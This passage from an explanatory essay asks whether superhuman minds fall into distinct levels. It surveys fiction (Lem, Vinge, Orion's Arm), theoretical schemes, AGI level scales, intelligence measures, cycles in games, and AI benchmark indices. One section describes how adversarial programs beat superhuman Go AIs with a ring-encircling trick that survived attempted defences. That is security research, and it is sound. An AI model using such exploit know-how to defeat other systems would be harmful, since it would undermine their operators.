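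All four players found AlphaZero's move in a larger share of positions in the final test. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that humans do not yet have but could eventually grasp.

The result is encouraging but rests on very little data. Each test had only twelve or sixteen positions, so one position changes a player's score by six to eight percentage points, and the smallest gain is one extra correct answer. The study had no control group of grandmasters who solved the same positions without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from warming up or from realising that the positions called for unusual moves. Even after the lesson, the players on average missed AlphaZero's move more than half the time.

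The filtering also limits what the study can show about universality. The researchers discarded every concept they could not teach to a weaker network, and these are the concepts most likely to be beyond people too. So the experiment shows that people can probably learn some of a superhuman system's ideas, but it can't show that they can learn all of them. Chess is also a favourable case for teaching, because the grandmasters knew the rules and goal as well as AlphaZero did and had spent most of their lives on the game.

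Professional Go players have had longer to learn from machines. Marc Lanctot, one of the researchers behind AlphaGo, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that he was delighted to see the creative moves of superhuman programs improve human play. He was referring to a 2023 study in which Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong program to assess 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared, and players also tried more moves that nobody had played before.

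Better moves needn't mean better understanding, because a player can memorise what a program recommends. In a 2025 study of about 750,000 professional moves, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that play improved most early in the game. They attribute this to greater uncertainty at that stage, but memorising also helps most then, because opening positions recur and later ones hardly ever do. The grandmaster study, though small, is better evidence about understanding because it tested players on positions they had not seen.

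Newer systems may make better teachers than AlphaZero because, as *AI Finds A Way* notes, models can now explain their moves in English. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes how a model might teach something like "superhuman chess concept 23". The model would give examples, answer questions and make up quizzes to find gaps in the student's understanding. The student would then judge whether the concept was present in new positions, and an examiner would compare the answers with the model's. A student who passed would have learned to recognise the concept but might still be unable to say what it was, much like an expert sorting chicks.

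## Schemes that sort superhuman minds into levels

A grandmaster who learns one of AlphaZero's ideas can foresee moves that would have been surprising before, so the grandmaster's prediction horizon has moved. Chislenko wanted to replace "singularity" with "Concept Horizon" partly for this reason. A horizon implies an observer, people can reach it at many different points, and it recedes as they approach. If every mind has its own horizon, it seems possible to define a series of levels, each consisting of what minds one level below cannot foresee.

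### Levels built from horizons

Lorrey drew a chart of this idea for the debate between Finney and colleagues. It plots advancement against time, with the observer's present at the centre. Observers always call their own position on the curve "human". Lorrey thought that as observers advanced, they might see further both up and down the curve, and come to count more primitive forms of life as human, provided the two sides could communicate. He also believed that some people alive in 1998 were already past other people's horizons, because those others would find internet culture incomprehensible.

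This last example conflates what is unfamiliar with what a person cannot follow. Vinge's Mark Twain had never seen a computer either, but Vinge expected him to catch up in a day or two.

Even with better examples, horizons alone don't produce levels that everyone shares. Suppose a single number could describe a mind's ability, with an ordinary human at 1, and every mind could usefully foresee the behaviour of minds up to twice as able as itself. Levels counted from the human would have boundaries at 2, 4 and 8, while levels counted from a mind at 1.5 would have boundaries at 3, 6 and 12. A mind at 2.5 would be beyond the human's horizon but within the other mind's, and neither observer would be mistaken.

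Sorting minds into fixed levels requires either that minds can't survive between levels or that somebody chooses the boundaries. Novelists have mostly imagined such gaps, while AI researchers have mostly chosen boundaries.

Vinge granted that "horizon" had one advantage in suggesting that change continues. He still expected a larger change than the word implied, although he added that augmented participants "might take it in stride". He also preferred "singularity" because a horizon seems to require a traveller who stays the same person along the way, and he doubted that anyone would. For this reason, he compared the change to an embryo growing into a child.

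His doubt matters to people who hope to learn about the next level from someone who has reached it. A person who remained much the same could describe it in terms that old friends would understand, but nobody could do this if reaching the level replaced the person. Still, a change too great for a person's identity to survive can be easy to foresee, just as doctors can describe quite accurately what an embryo will look like in twelve weeks.

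### Zones in Lem and Vinge

Before Vinge wrote his *Omni* column, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined levels of intelligence with gaps between them. They appear in "Golem XIV", a story in *Imaginary Magnitude* told as lectures by a supercomputer that the American military built to plan wars but that refused to plan them.

Golem puts the human brain at zero on its scale and gives animals negative values. If someone kept strengthening a human brain, Golem says, it would pass through IQs of 200, 300 and 400 until it entered a "zone of silence", where it could no longer work as the weaker mind it had been but could not yet work as a stronger one. A mind that gets through differs from those below the zone as human understanding differs from a monkey's. There are more zones above this one, but Golem doesn't know how many.

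Natural evolution can't cross a zone, because an animal whose mind is paralysed doesn't survive to have offspring. Golem crossed the first one by dividing itself into a part to be rebuilt and a part that did the rebuilding. It also kept a rescue program in case the attempt failed, but realised afterwards that the program could not have worked. Its predecessor, Golem XIII, took another route and got stuck, which the engineers called a "schizophrenic defect". A machine named Honest Annie has crossed one more zone than Golem, and Golem finds Annie about as hard to talk to as people find Golem.

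The zones also branch. The first has two ways through and the second at least three, leading to different kinds of mind, and nobody can tell in advance which kinds will be able to climb further. Golem compares the dead ends to insects, which have more species than all other animals together but are committed to external skeletons. The number of zones a mind has crossed therefore doesn't fully describe it, since two minds that have each crossed two zones might have little in common.

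Golem argues that no mind can plan its own ascent safely, citing Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931. Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, could be listed by a program, and is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, then some true statements can't be derived from it, including the statement that the set is consistent. Golem concludes that each step up requires richer means than the mind taking it has.

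The comparison supports only part of this conclusion. A mathematician can strengthen a set of axioms by adding one line stating that the set is consistent, but the old axioms can't prove that the addition is safe. Gödel's result is therefore a fair model for Golem's uncertainty about whether it was entering "a trap or a tunnel", but not for the claim that the next step is too demanding to take.

Lem wrote that he shared many of Golem's opinions about the accidental creation of man, though not its view that human emotions are redundant. But the proofs Golem mentions for its science of the zones exist only in the story. Golem also says that a twelfth-zone brain would need an ocean to cool it and that an eighteenth-zone brain would turn the continents to lava, but it doesn't show how it worked this out.

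In Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a mind's limits depend on where it is in the galaxy. Near the centre, in the Unthinking Depths, even human-level thought is impossible. Earth is in the Slow Zone, where nothing travels faster than light and no machine becomes more intelligent than a person. Further out, in the Beyond, ships can travel faster than light and machines can be more intelligent than people. Superhuman Powers live in the outermost region, the Transcend. A ship that strays inward loses any abilities that the physics of the inner zone doesn't allow.

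These boundaries limit abilities but don't necessarily limit understanding. In the 1998 exchange, Damien Sullivan pointed out that the High Beyond sells goods that the Lower Beyond can't make "even when understood there". He then rewrote his description of the High Beyond to describe Western economies, replacing exotic physics with mass literacy and reliable contracts. In both versions, the individuals are much like those elsewhere but better organised. Sullivan's comparison shows why it is risky to infer levels of mind from levels of output. A company that launches a satellite network can do far more than a village workshop, even though its engineers have the same kind of mind as the workshop's workers.

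### The six levels of Orion's Arm

Orion's Arm is an online science fiction setting that volunteers have been writing since 2000. Anders Sandberg, who counted the nine meanings of "singularity", is one of its writers. The project's *Singularities* credits Vinge with the singularity and Lem with the word "toposophy", which the project uses for the study of how minds can grow. In the setting's future history, going beyond human intelligence turned out to be "a multi-level affair".

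Orion's Arm's *Singularity Levels*, first published in December 2001, lists six levels above the human one and leaves room for hypothetical ones above those.

| Level | Typical size | What the entry says about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sometimes a human-sized body | Thinks thousands of times faster than people and solves problems that no ordinary human can |
| 2 | Not given | Stands to level 1 as level 1 stands to humans |
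| 3 | A computer the size of a moon, or several the size of asteroids | Can make crude wormholes |
| 4 | Several moons, or a very large planet | Can make advanced wormholes and engines that need no propellant |
| 5 | Several giant planets, with some computers built around stars | Can create universes that nobody can enter |
| 6 | Thousands of such computers | Can create universes that others can enter |

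The level number is supposed to be a "super-exponential/logarithmic" measure of creative problem-solving and other qualities, but the entry gives no formula. According to the entry, minds on a lower level find the results of a higher one unpredictable and even inconceivable. The scale also allows fractional grades such as 1.1 and 1.2. If a mind can improve by tenths from 1.0 to 1.9, why should the next tenth put it beyond the understanding of a mind at 1.9?

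According to the Orion's Arm article on toposophy, extra memory, new skills and additional processors improve the quality of a mind's thought for a while, until the mind reaches a barrier. Its level number indicates which barrier it is close to. Neither the working memory of 15,000 people nor speed alone would get a mind past the first barrier. On this account, fractions measure progress within one design, and whole numbers mark a change of design. This fits badly with the entry for level 1, which describes that level mainly in terms of speed.

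A first-level machine in this setting can't reach the second level just by enhancing itself. Someone has to build a new second-level mind from its memories and templates. Goals crucial to the old mind may become unstable or irrelevant in the new one, and some people in the setting regard the process as closer to reincarnation than to promotion. Losing one's identity, a possibility Vinge raised, is therefore a standard risk of moving up a level.

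The toposophy article treats as unsolved whether every way past a barrier leads to the same kind of mind, whether paths that lead to different kinds can meet again higher up, and whether the ladder ever ends. *Maximum Toposophic Level* (Boese 2011) describes theorists who hold that level 6 is the highest possible, that today's greatest minds have followed a dead-end path, or that any level 7 mind would be insane. A paragraph that another contributor added in 2024 suggests that the scale probably becomes arbitrary above level 6, because two minds that each span millions of stars may be too different to belong in one class. The same could be true lower down if different ways past the first barrier lead to different kinds of mind.

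Orion's Arm also includes a rival scheme, the Forad scale, which sorts minds by the kinds of thinking they can do. It lists cognition, sensation and emotion for animals, then self-awareness, language, rationality, abstraction and numeracy for people. For the first superhuman class, it lists foresight, oversight, "ideogenesis", "translogic" and "autoscience". Readers can check the first two lists against creatures they know, but the third consists of abilities people already have to some degree, such as foresight, and invented words that don't explain what the minds can do. For the next class up, the article says that nobody could even vaguely summarise the new kinds of thought. A human writer can state that a mind thinks in a new way but can't give an example, a problem Campbell had warned Vinge about in the 1960s.

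Minds on lower levels can't check these ratings. No one below a very high mind knows its exact level, such minds don't tend to reveal it, and people take much of what they believe about them on faith from other superhuman sources. Scientists can observe only a mind's physical size and some of what it does. *Toposophic Levels and Mental Abilities*, another of the project's articles, describes a smaller example, a reliable test that superhuman minds have for human-level awareness in other creatures. The test apparently uses an offshoot of Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence), but no one below the first level can understand their explanation of it.

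### Perceptual Transcends and AI++

Yudkowsky proposed a level scheme as serious theory at 17, in his essay "Staring into the Singularity". His December email *Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky, 1996) quotes its definitions. He measured "smartness" by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can comprehend and what it can invent. The solution to a sudoku puzzle, for example, may be obvious only in retrospect, when the grid is filled in and anyone can see that it is right.

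A "Perceptual Transcend" happens when everything a mind could once comprehend becomes obvious in retrospect, and everything it could once invent becomes obvious. The structures that one generation had to assemble in thought become the basic units of the next generation's thinking. After one such step, a mind could perceive all of human knowledge at once, as people now see a picture.

People already take small steps of this sort. A child learning to read works out a word letter by letter, while an adult recognises it whole. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues measured something similar in AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program. Its network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move it ranked highest, without looking ahead. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which did look ahead, was rated 3,144. The Elo formula predicts that the newer network would score about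 37 points in 100 games against it. The newer network could therefore find without search much of what the older program had to search for.

Neither example involves a gap in understanding. The child can still read the adult's book, slowly, and the older Go program can find the newer network's good moves by searching. Yudkowsky thought a step covering all of human knowledge would be different. He wrote that human brains couldn't comprehend the new basic units and could only simulate them "through billions of years of labor", which made it practically irrelevant that all computers are universal. His scheme is therefore consistent with the universality argument, because it describes a difference in effort rather than in kind, though the effort is too great for anyone to make.

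Yudkowsky counted one Perceptual Transcend as a singularity for all practical purposes. He doubted there would be a second, because he had thought of the idea in about thirty seconds and superhuman minds could probably find a better way to improve. He now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defined three levels by their distance from human intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers used these terms to argue that each stage would lead to the next. His definitions don't require higher minds to be incomprehensible to lower ones.

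The comparison with a mouse is vivid but hard to apply, because the definition works only if a single scale covers the mouse, the human and the superhuman mind. Every mouse scores zero on a test that separates the most intelligent human from other people, and nearly all people do equally well on a test that a mouse can attempt, such as finding food in a simple maze. Neither test measures the distance from mouse to human in units that also apply above the human level.

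### Scales for AI systems

*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, avoids this difficulty by comparing machines only with people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work.) An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues rated narrow systems separately from general ones and put ChatGPT and its rivals at the lowest general level, Emerging.

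A scale based on human percentiles can't distinguish between systems that outperform every human. Morris and colleagues put both AlphaZero and Stockfish in the highest class for narrow systems, although AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish in a match with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. They suggest that a general system in the top class might do things people can't do at all, such as communicate with animals, but they don't divide the class further.

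*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, concentrates on the top of the range, particularly on skill at AI research. It has four main milestones:

- A superhuman coder can do all the programming in AI research. With 5 per cent of its computing power, the company could run thirty times as many copies as it has research engineers, each working thirty times as fast as the best of them.
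- A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than the best human.
- An artificial superintelligence is much better than the best human at every intellectual task.

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that these systems would speed up progress in AI by factors of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. A system could reach a milestone without speeding up progress as much as forecast.

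In December 2025 they published a new model with somewhat different milestones. It begins with an automated coder that can replace a company's whole programming staff, and it adds a stage at which one system is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. It defines "superintelligence" as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

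In chess, this can be calculated from ratings. An ordinary grandmaster is rated about 2500, and Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in history, peaked at 2882. Adding twice that 382-point gap to Carlsen's peak gives 3646. The best programs have roughly that rating on computer lists, although these lists aren't closely tied to human ratings. The same calculation can't be done for AI research or diplomacy, because neither has an agreed numerical measure of skill.

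Both versions divide superhuman ability in AI research into two levels. The same measure could also divide general superintelligence, with further levels at four and eight times the human gap. These boundaries would be arbitrary, like contour lines on a map, but they would not imply anything about what minds below them could understand.

### Which steps could be tested

| Scheme | What defines a step | Steps above human | What cannot cross a boundary | Offered as |
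|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorrey's horizon | What an observer can't foresee | No fixed number | The observer's forecasts | Informal theory |
| Lem's zones | A paralysis that only redesign overcomes | Unknown | Natural evolution | Fiction |
| Vinge's zones | Position in the galaxy | Two | Advanced technology moving inward | Fiction |
| Orion's Arm levels | A barrier and a new design of mind | Six or more | Understanding from below | Fiction |
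| Orion's Arm, Forad scale | New kinds of thinking | Three | The new kinds of thinking | Fiction |
| Yudkowsky's Perceptual Transcend | Thoughts become perceptions | Probably one | Human understanding, in practice | Theory, later disowned |
| Chalmers | Distance beyond the best human | Two | Nothing | Theory |
| *Levels of AGI* | Share of skilled adults outperformed | One | Nothing | Research classification |
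| *AI 2027* | Skill at AI research, then at everything | Four | Nothing | Forecast |

If people define a level as inconceivable to the minds below it, no discovery could show that those minds can conceive of it. The definition leaves open whether any mind is on that level. This is hard for the minds below it to establish, because people can show that they don't yet understand a machine but not that they never could.

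Researchers could look for boundaries among minds less capable than their own. They could train each program in a series of increasing strength to predict the next program's decisions, then measure its accuracy. Accuracy should drop sharply at certain points, even with extra training, if minds come in fixed levels, and fall gradually if horizons only recede. The results from Maia, the chess program that imitates people, look gradual, but they cover only amateurs. The study that taught AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters could offer better evidence, because Schut and colleagues discarded every concept that a weaker network failed to learn. Researchers could give that network far more examples and training time to see which of the discarded concepts it still couldn't learn.

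If the barriers in Lem and Orion's Arm exist, tests should show that a given design stops improving as it gets more hardware, and that a different design then does much better. One such plateau would show only that one design had reached its limit. It wouldn't support the Borodin Conjecture in Orion's Arm, which states that every possible mind above a certain basic intelligence has a barrier somewhere above it. No number of plateaus could prove the conjecture, and the project's own article describes it as unproven.

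Mathematicians have proved that machines that solve halting problems form a hierarchy with distinct levels. These machines are hypothetical, so the proof gives no reason to expect such levels among minds that run on real computers.

The percentile levels are much easier to test, once people agree on a list of tasks and a group of skilled adults to compare with. Testers can then measure whether a system outperforms 99 per cent of those adults, though setting the boundary at 99 per cent rather than 98 is a matter of convenience.

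In at least some fields, lower minds can verify a higher mind's rating. People who would lose every game to the best chess programs still rank those programs accurately by having them play each other and counting the wins. The rankings don't show whether the stronger program thinks in a new way or just does more of what the weaker one does.

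## Whether minds can be ranked on one scale

Chess programs can be ranked by playing them against each other, but no similar contest covers minds in general. Most schemes of levels still assume that minds can be ranked, so that of any two minds, either one is more able or they are equal. They also tend to assume that a single number can describe a mind's ability, and that gaps between the numbers are wide enough to separate the levels.

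Each assumption can hold while the next one fails. The finishing order of a race shows which of any two runners was faster, but without the times it doesn't show whether third place finished one second or ten minutes after the runner-up. Even with the times, the runners may have finished at such even intervals that no natural line separates the fast from the slow. Mathematicians call an order total if it covers every pair, as the finishing order does, and partial if it leaves some pairs uncompared.

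### Three minds and three abilities

Suppose three minds take tests of mathematics, persuasion and engineering, each marked out of 100. To give each mind a single score, someone has to decide how much each test counts. In each of the last three columns below, one test counts for half the total and the other two for a quarter each.

| Mind | Mathematics | Persuasion | Engineering | Total if mathematics counts half | Total if persuasion counts half | Total if engineering counts half |
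|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 67.5 | 55 | 57.5 |
| B | 50 | 90 | 40 | 57.5 | 67.5 | 55 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 90 | 55 | 57.5 | 67.5 |

Each mind comes first in one test, and if the tests count equally, all three tie at 60. Comparing the minds in pairs by who wins more tests doesn't rank them either, because A beats B in mathematics and engineering, B beats C in mathematics and persuasion, and C beats A in persuasion and engineering.

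A fourth mind that scored 95 in everything would rank first whatever the weights. A partial order is therefore enough to rank a superintelligence above people, as long as it is better than they are at everything that counts. But a partial order may not rank several superintelligences with different strengths against each other, which a scheme with many levels would have to do.

In 1998, Hanson doubted for similar reasons that comprehension follows a single ranking. He thought the idea ignored findings from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour about the many dimensions of intelligence. Animals have impressive specific skills but little ability to abstract from their experience, while the computers of the time had general abilities but few useful skills. There is no obvious way to rank a bat that catches moths in the dark against a desktop computer from 1998. The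 objection is weaker if abilities mostly rise together, which researchers can measure.

### Counting every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid picking a few tests by counting every task that a computer could set. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

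Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
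- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine".
- Υ(*π*) is the agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits, about one in a billion. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments with the most weight.

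Deep Blue scores very low because it earns little reward outside chess, which is only one fairly complex environment among many. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it exploits simple patterns almost everywhere. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the best expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, and no program can calculate *K* in every case, so Legg and Veness (2011) looked for an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They noted that a practical test is not straightforward to build.

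The formula gives every agent a number, so any two can be compared, but critics dispute how it weights environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Something as complicated as running a hospital would then hardly count. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Simple explanations are often a good first guess, but it doesn't follow that simple tasks should decide which mind is more intelligent.

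### How the reference machine changes the ranking

An environment's complexity also depends on the programming language of the reference machine, since a task that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. Legg and Hutter note that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the complexity, equal to the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But an environment's weight halves with each added bit, so a 20-bit translator could change the weight by a factor of about a million.

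Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of weights for different environments can reverse the ranking. They imagine an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, or to "hell", where it is always 0, and they give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. An agent that happens to choose heaven scores more than 0.999, however stupid it is, and one that chooses hell scores less than 0.001. With suitable weights, AIXI comes close to the bottom and an agent that does nothing comes close to the top.

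Such weights are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural, but nobody has found a rule for what makes a machine natural. One could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine. So universal intelligence still requires someone to choose the weights, as in the three-minds example, but they do so by choosing a programming language.

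Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent outdoes another across all computable environments. If one agent earns more than a second in some environment, the two must at some point act differently in the same situation. Another environment can then be built that leads up to this situation and, from there, gives the maximum reward forever to any agent that acts as the second does, and nothing to any other.

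Legg and Hutter gave an example in which a less intelligent player can do better than a more intelligent one. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each, one at a time. The player gets the note for a yes and loses it for a no, but a yes in the thirteenth round gets the player shot. A player not intelligent enough to notice that saying yes earns money might say no in that round and survive.

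This result matters less in practice than it seems to. There are few real tasks in which noticing a pattern makes someone do worse. One mind can also easily be better than another at every task in a narrower set, though people have to agree on the set before they can use it to rank minds.

### Ranks that continue past infinity

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) ranks minds by what they know instead of what they do. He uses ordinals, which extend the whole numbers beyond the finite. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, ω² and far larger ones.

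Alexander uses programs to represent ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints only the program for 0 stands for 1, and a program that prints only the program for 1 stands for 2. In general, a program whose output consists entirely of such programs stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all of theirs. A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever therefore stands for ω. An agent's rank is the smallest ordinal larger than those of all the programs that the agent knows stand for ordinals.

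These agents are very unlike real minds. They have unlimited time, know nothing false, know every logical consequence of what they know, and do nothing but list facts in an empty room. Alexander proves that if agent A knows the code of agent B and knows that B is truthful, A has the higher rank:

1. A knows B's code, so A can write a program that lists every ordinal program B recognises.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that everything on the list is genuine.
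3. A program that lists only genuine ordinal programs is itself one, and it stands for an ordinal larger than any on the list.
4. So A knows a larger ordinal than any that B knows.

The ranks never end, because one can always add 1 to an ordinal. Some ranks have something like a gap below them, since repeatedly adding 1 to a whole number never reaches ω. An agent ranked at ω could design an endless series of agents, each more intelligent than the last, and still outrank them all. The gap looks a little like one of Lem's zones, except that it doesn't stop anyone from understanding what lies above it. The program for ω is a few lines long, and a student can follow it in minutes.

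Alexander takes his theorem as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because a designer would presumably know its machine's code and truthfulness, and the theorem would then rank the designer above the machine. But the theorem is about agents with unlimited time. AlphaZero's programmers knew its code and could work out every move it would make if they had unlimited time, but in practice it would still beat them at chess. Alexander grants that true intelligence is probably not a total order, and compares his measure to an IQ test, which gives everyone a number anyway.

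### Cycles among players

Games offer some of the clearest evidence on whether real abilities form a total order, because the rules settle who wins. Rock, paper and scissors beat each other in a circle, like the three minds above. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) examined how much of this circularity there is in the games of skill that people play.

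"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" pictures each game as a spinning top. Its height represents playing strength, and its width represents how many ways of playing at that strength beat one another in cycles. The top is widest around the middle and narrows towards both ends, because players of moderate strength have many styles that counter each other, while the best players have few stylistic weaknesses left.

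Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. In their construction, every strategy has an identity number, and the players begin by placing stones on their own halves of the board in a pattern that encodes their numbers. Each then looks up in a shared table which of the two should win, and the loser gives up. People don't play Go this way, so the proof shows that enormous cycles are possible but not that they occur among real players.

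In the experiments, the researchers created about 1,000 programs for each of several games and worked out how every pair would fare. The programs searched to different depths, and some tried to lose. Cycles were most common among programs of middling strength and rarer among the strongest, which fits the spinning-top shape. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in more than 10,000 real games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

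In some contests, cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A grow wider as play improves. One example is Blotto, a game in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices, and any fixed plan loses to some other plan. If superhuman minds competed by hiding their plans from each other, as companies and armies often do, their contests might be more like Blotto than chess, and the results would give no clear ranking even among the strongest.

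Czarnecki and colleagues also define levels exactly. They divide a game's strategies into layers so that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in the lower ones, and cycles occur only within a layer. Any game meets this definition if all its strategies go into one layer, but a single layer is useless for ranking. They add that, in practice, the strategies of real games don't fall into neat layers. Even if they did, the layers would show only who beats whom, not that the losers couldn't understand the winners.

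### How amateurs can beat superhuman Go programs

For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. If cycles become rarer towards the top, superhuman players should be among the easiest to rank, but this result is a large exception.

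The attacking program doesn't play Go well. It lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The trick also works on other superhuman programs, and human experts can learn it well enough to win without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program online. The attacking program in an early version of the study beat KataGo but lost easily to amateurs, whom KataGo would normally beat.

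Wang and colleagues report that the weakness remained even when KataGo trained against the attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trick, many rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 78 to 91 per cent of games against the defended programs, mostly with variations on the same trick.

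The attacks show that a player can be far better than any human in ordinary games and still be far from perfect, which a single strength rating does not reveal. KataGo's rating was still a good summary of its results against opponents who played normally, and no amateur would have easily found the trick without the attacking program. The spinning top model may also be accurate at the highest level of skill, because a perfect player would have no such weakness.

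### The general factor in people and language models

Such weaknesses matter less to a ranking if they are exceptions and most abilities are correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He attributed this to a general factor, *g*, that contributes to every kind of mental performance. Later psychologists have found positive correlations between nearly all mental tests.

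Statisticians measure the strength of such a factor by the share of the variance (the spread in people's scores) that a single weighted total can account for. Suppose that people take ten tests and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.4. The best single total then accounts for

(1 + 9 × 0.4)/10 = 0.46

or 46 per cent of the variance. Real sets of tests typically give 40 to 50 per cent. The general factor is therefore the most useful single number for describing differences in people's test results, but about half of the differences lie elsewhere.

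The factor seems to be stronger in language models. In a 2023 study of more than 1,200 models, David Ilić found that one factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in their scores. Ilić and Gilles Gignac then studied 591 models on 12 tests and again found a general factor, along with a narrower one for knowledge and reading. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or something more like achievement, which depends on what a model has learned.

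A share of 85 per cent is less impressive than it sounds because the models differed so much in size and training. If researchers tested children aged 5 to 15 in arithmetic, reading and sprinting, the results would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. Among 15-year-olds, sprinting and arithmetic scores would barely correlate. Bigger models with more training similarly do better at nearly everything. This makes it easy to rank a large new model above a small old one, but doesn't determine how to rank two leading models that cost about the same to train.

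### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put AI models on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Models released years apart have seldom taken the same benchmarks, because new models soon get nearly full marks on the old ones. But if model A shares a benchmark with B, and B shares another with C, one can compare A with C through B. Ho and colleagues estimated all the models' abilities and all the benchmarks' difficulties together, using the formula

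score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) keeps every score between 0 and 1. When *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50 per cent.

Ho and colleagues rate OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 1.60 and GPT-5 (2025) at 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with *D* = 2 and *α* = 4, the formula gives a score of about 17 per cent for GPT-4 and about 93 per cent for GPT-5.

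They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. These scores were the ones used to fit it, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than the formula predicted on a test of programming and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

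The percentages don't prove that capability is one-dimensional. Ho and colleagues assumed a single number for simplicity, and they state that it can't capture everything a model can do. The choice of benchmarks also gives some skills more weight than others, although nobody sets the weights directly. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index's benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and "agentic" tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. If Epoch added twenty more coding benchmarks, models that are good at coding would probably move up.

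The published index uses different units from the paper. *Frontier Lag* explains that Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius fixed two points on his thermometer. A model at 150 is therefore not 15 per cent more capable than one at 130. Epoch gives scores of 142.7 for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 147.1 for its o3 (April 2025) and 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

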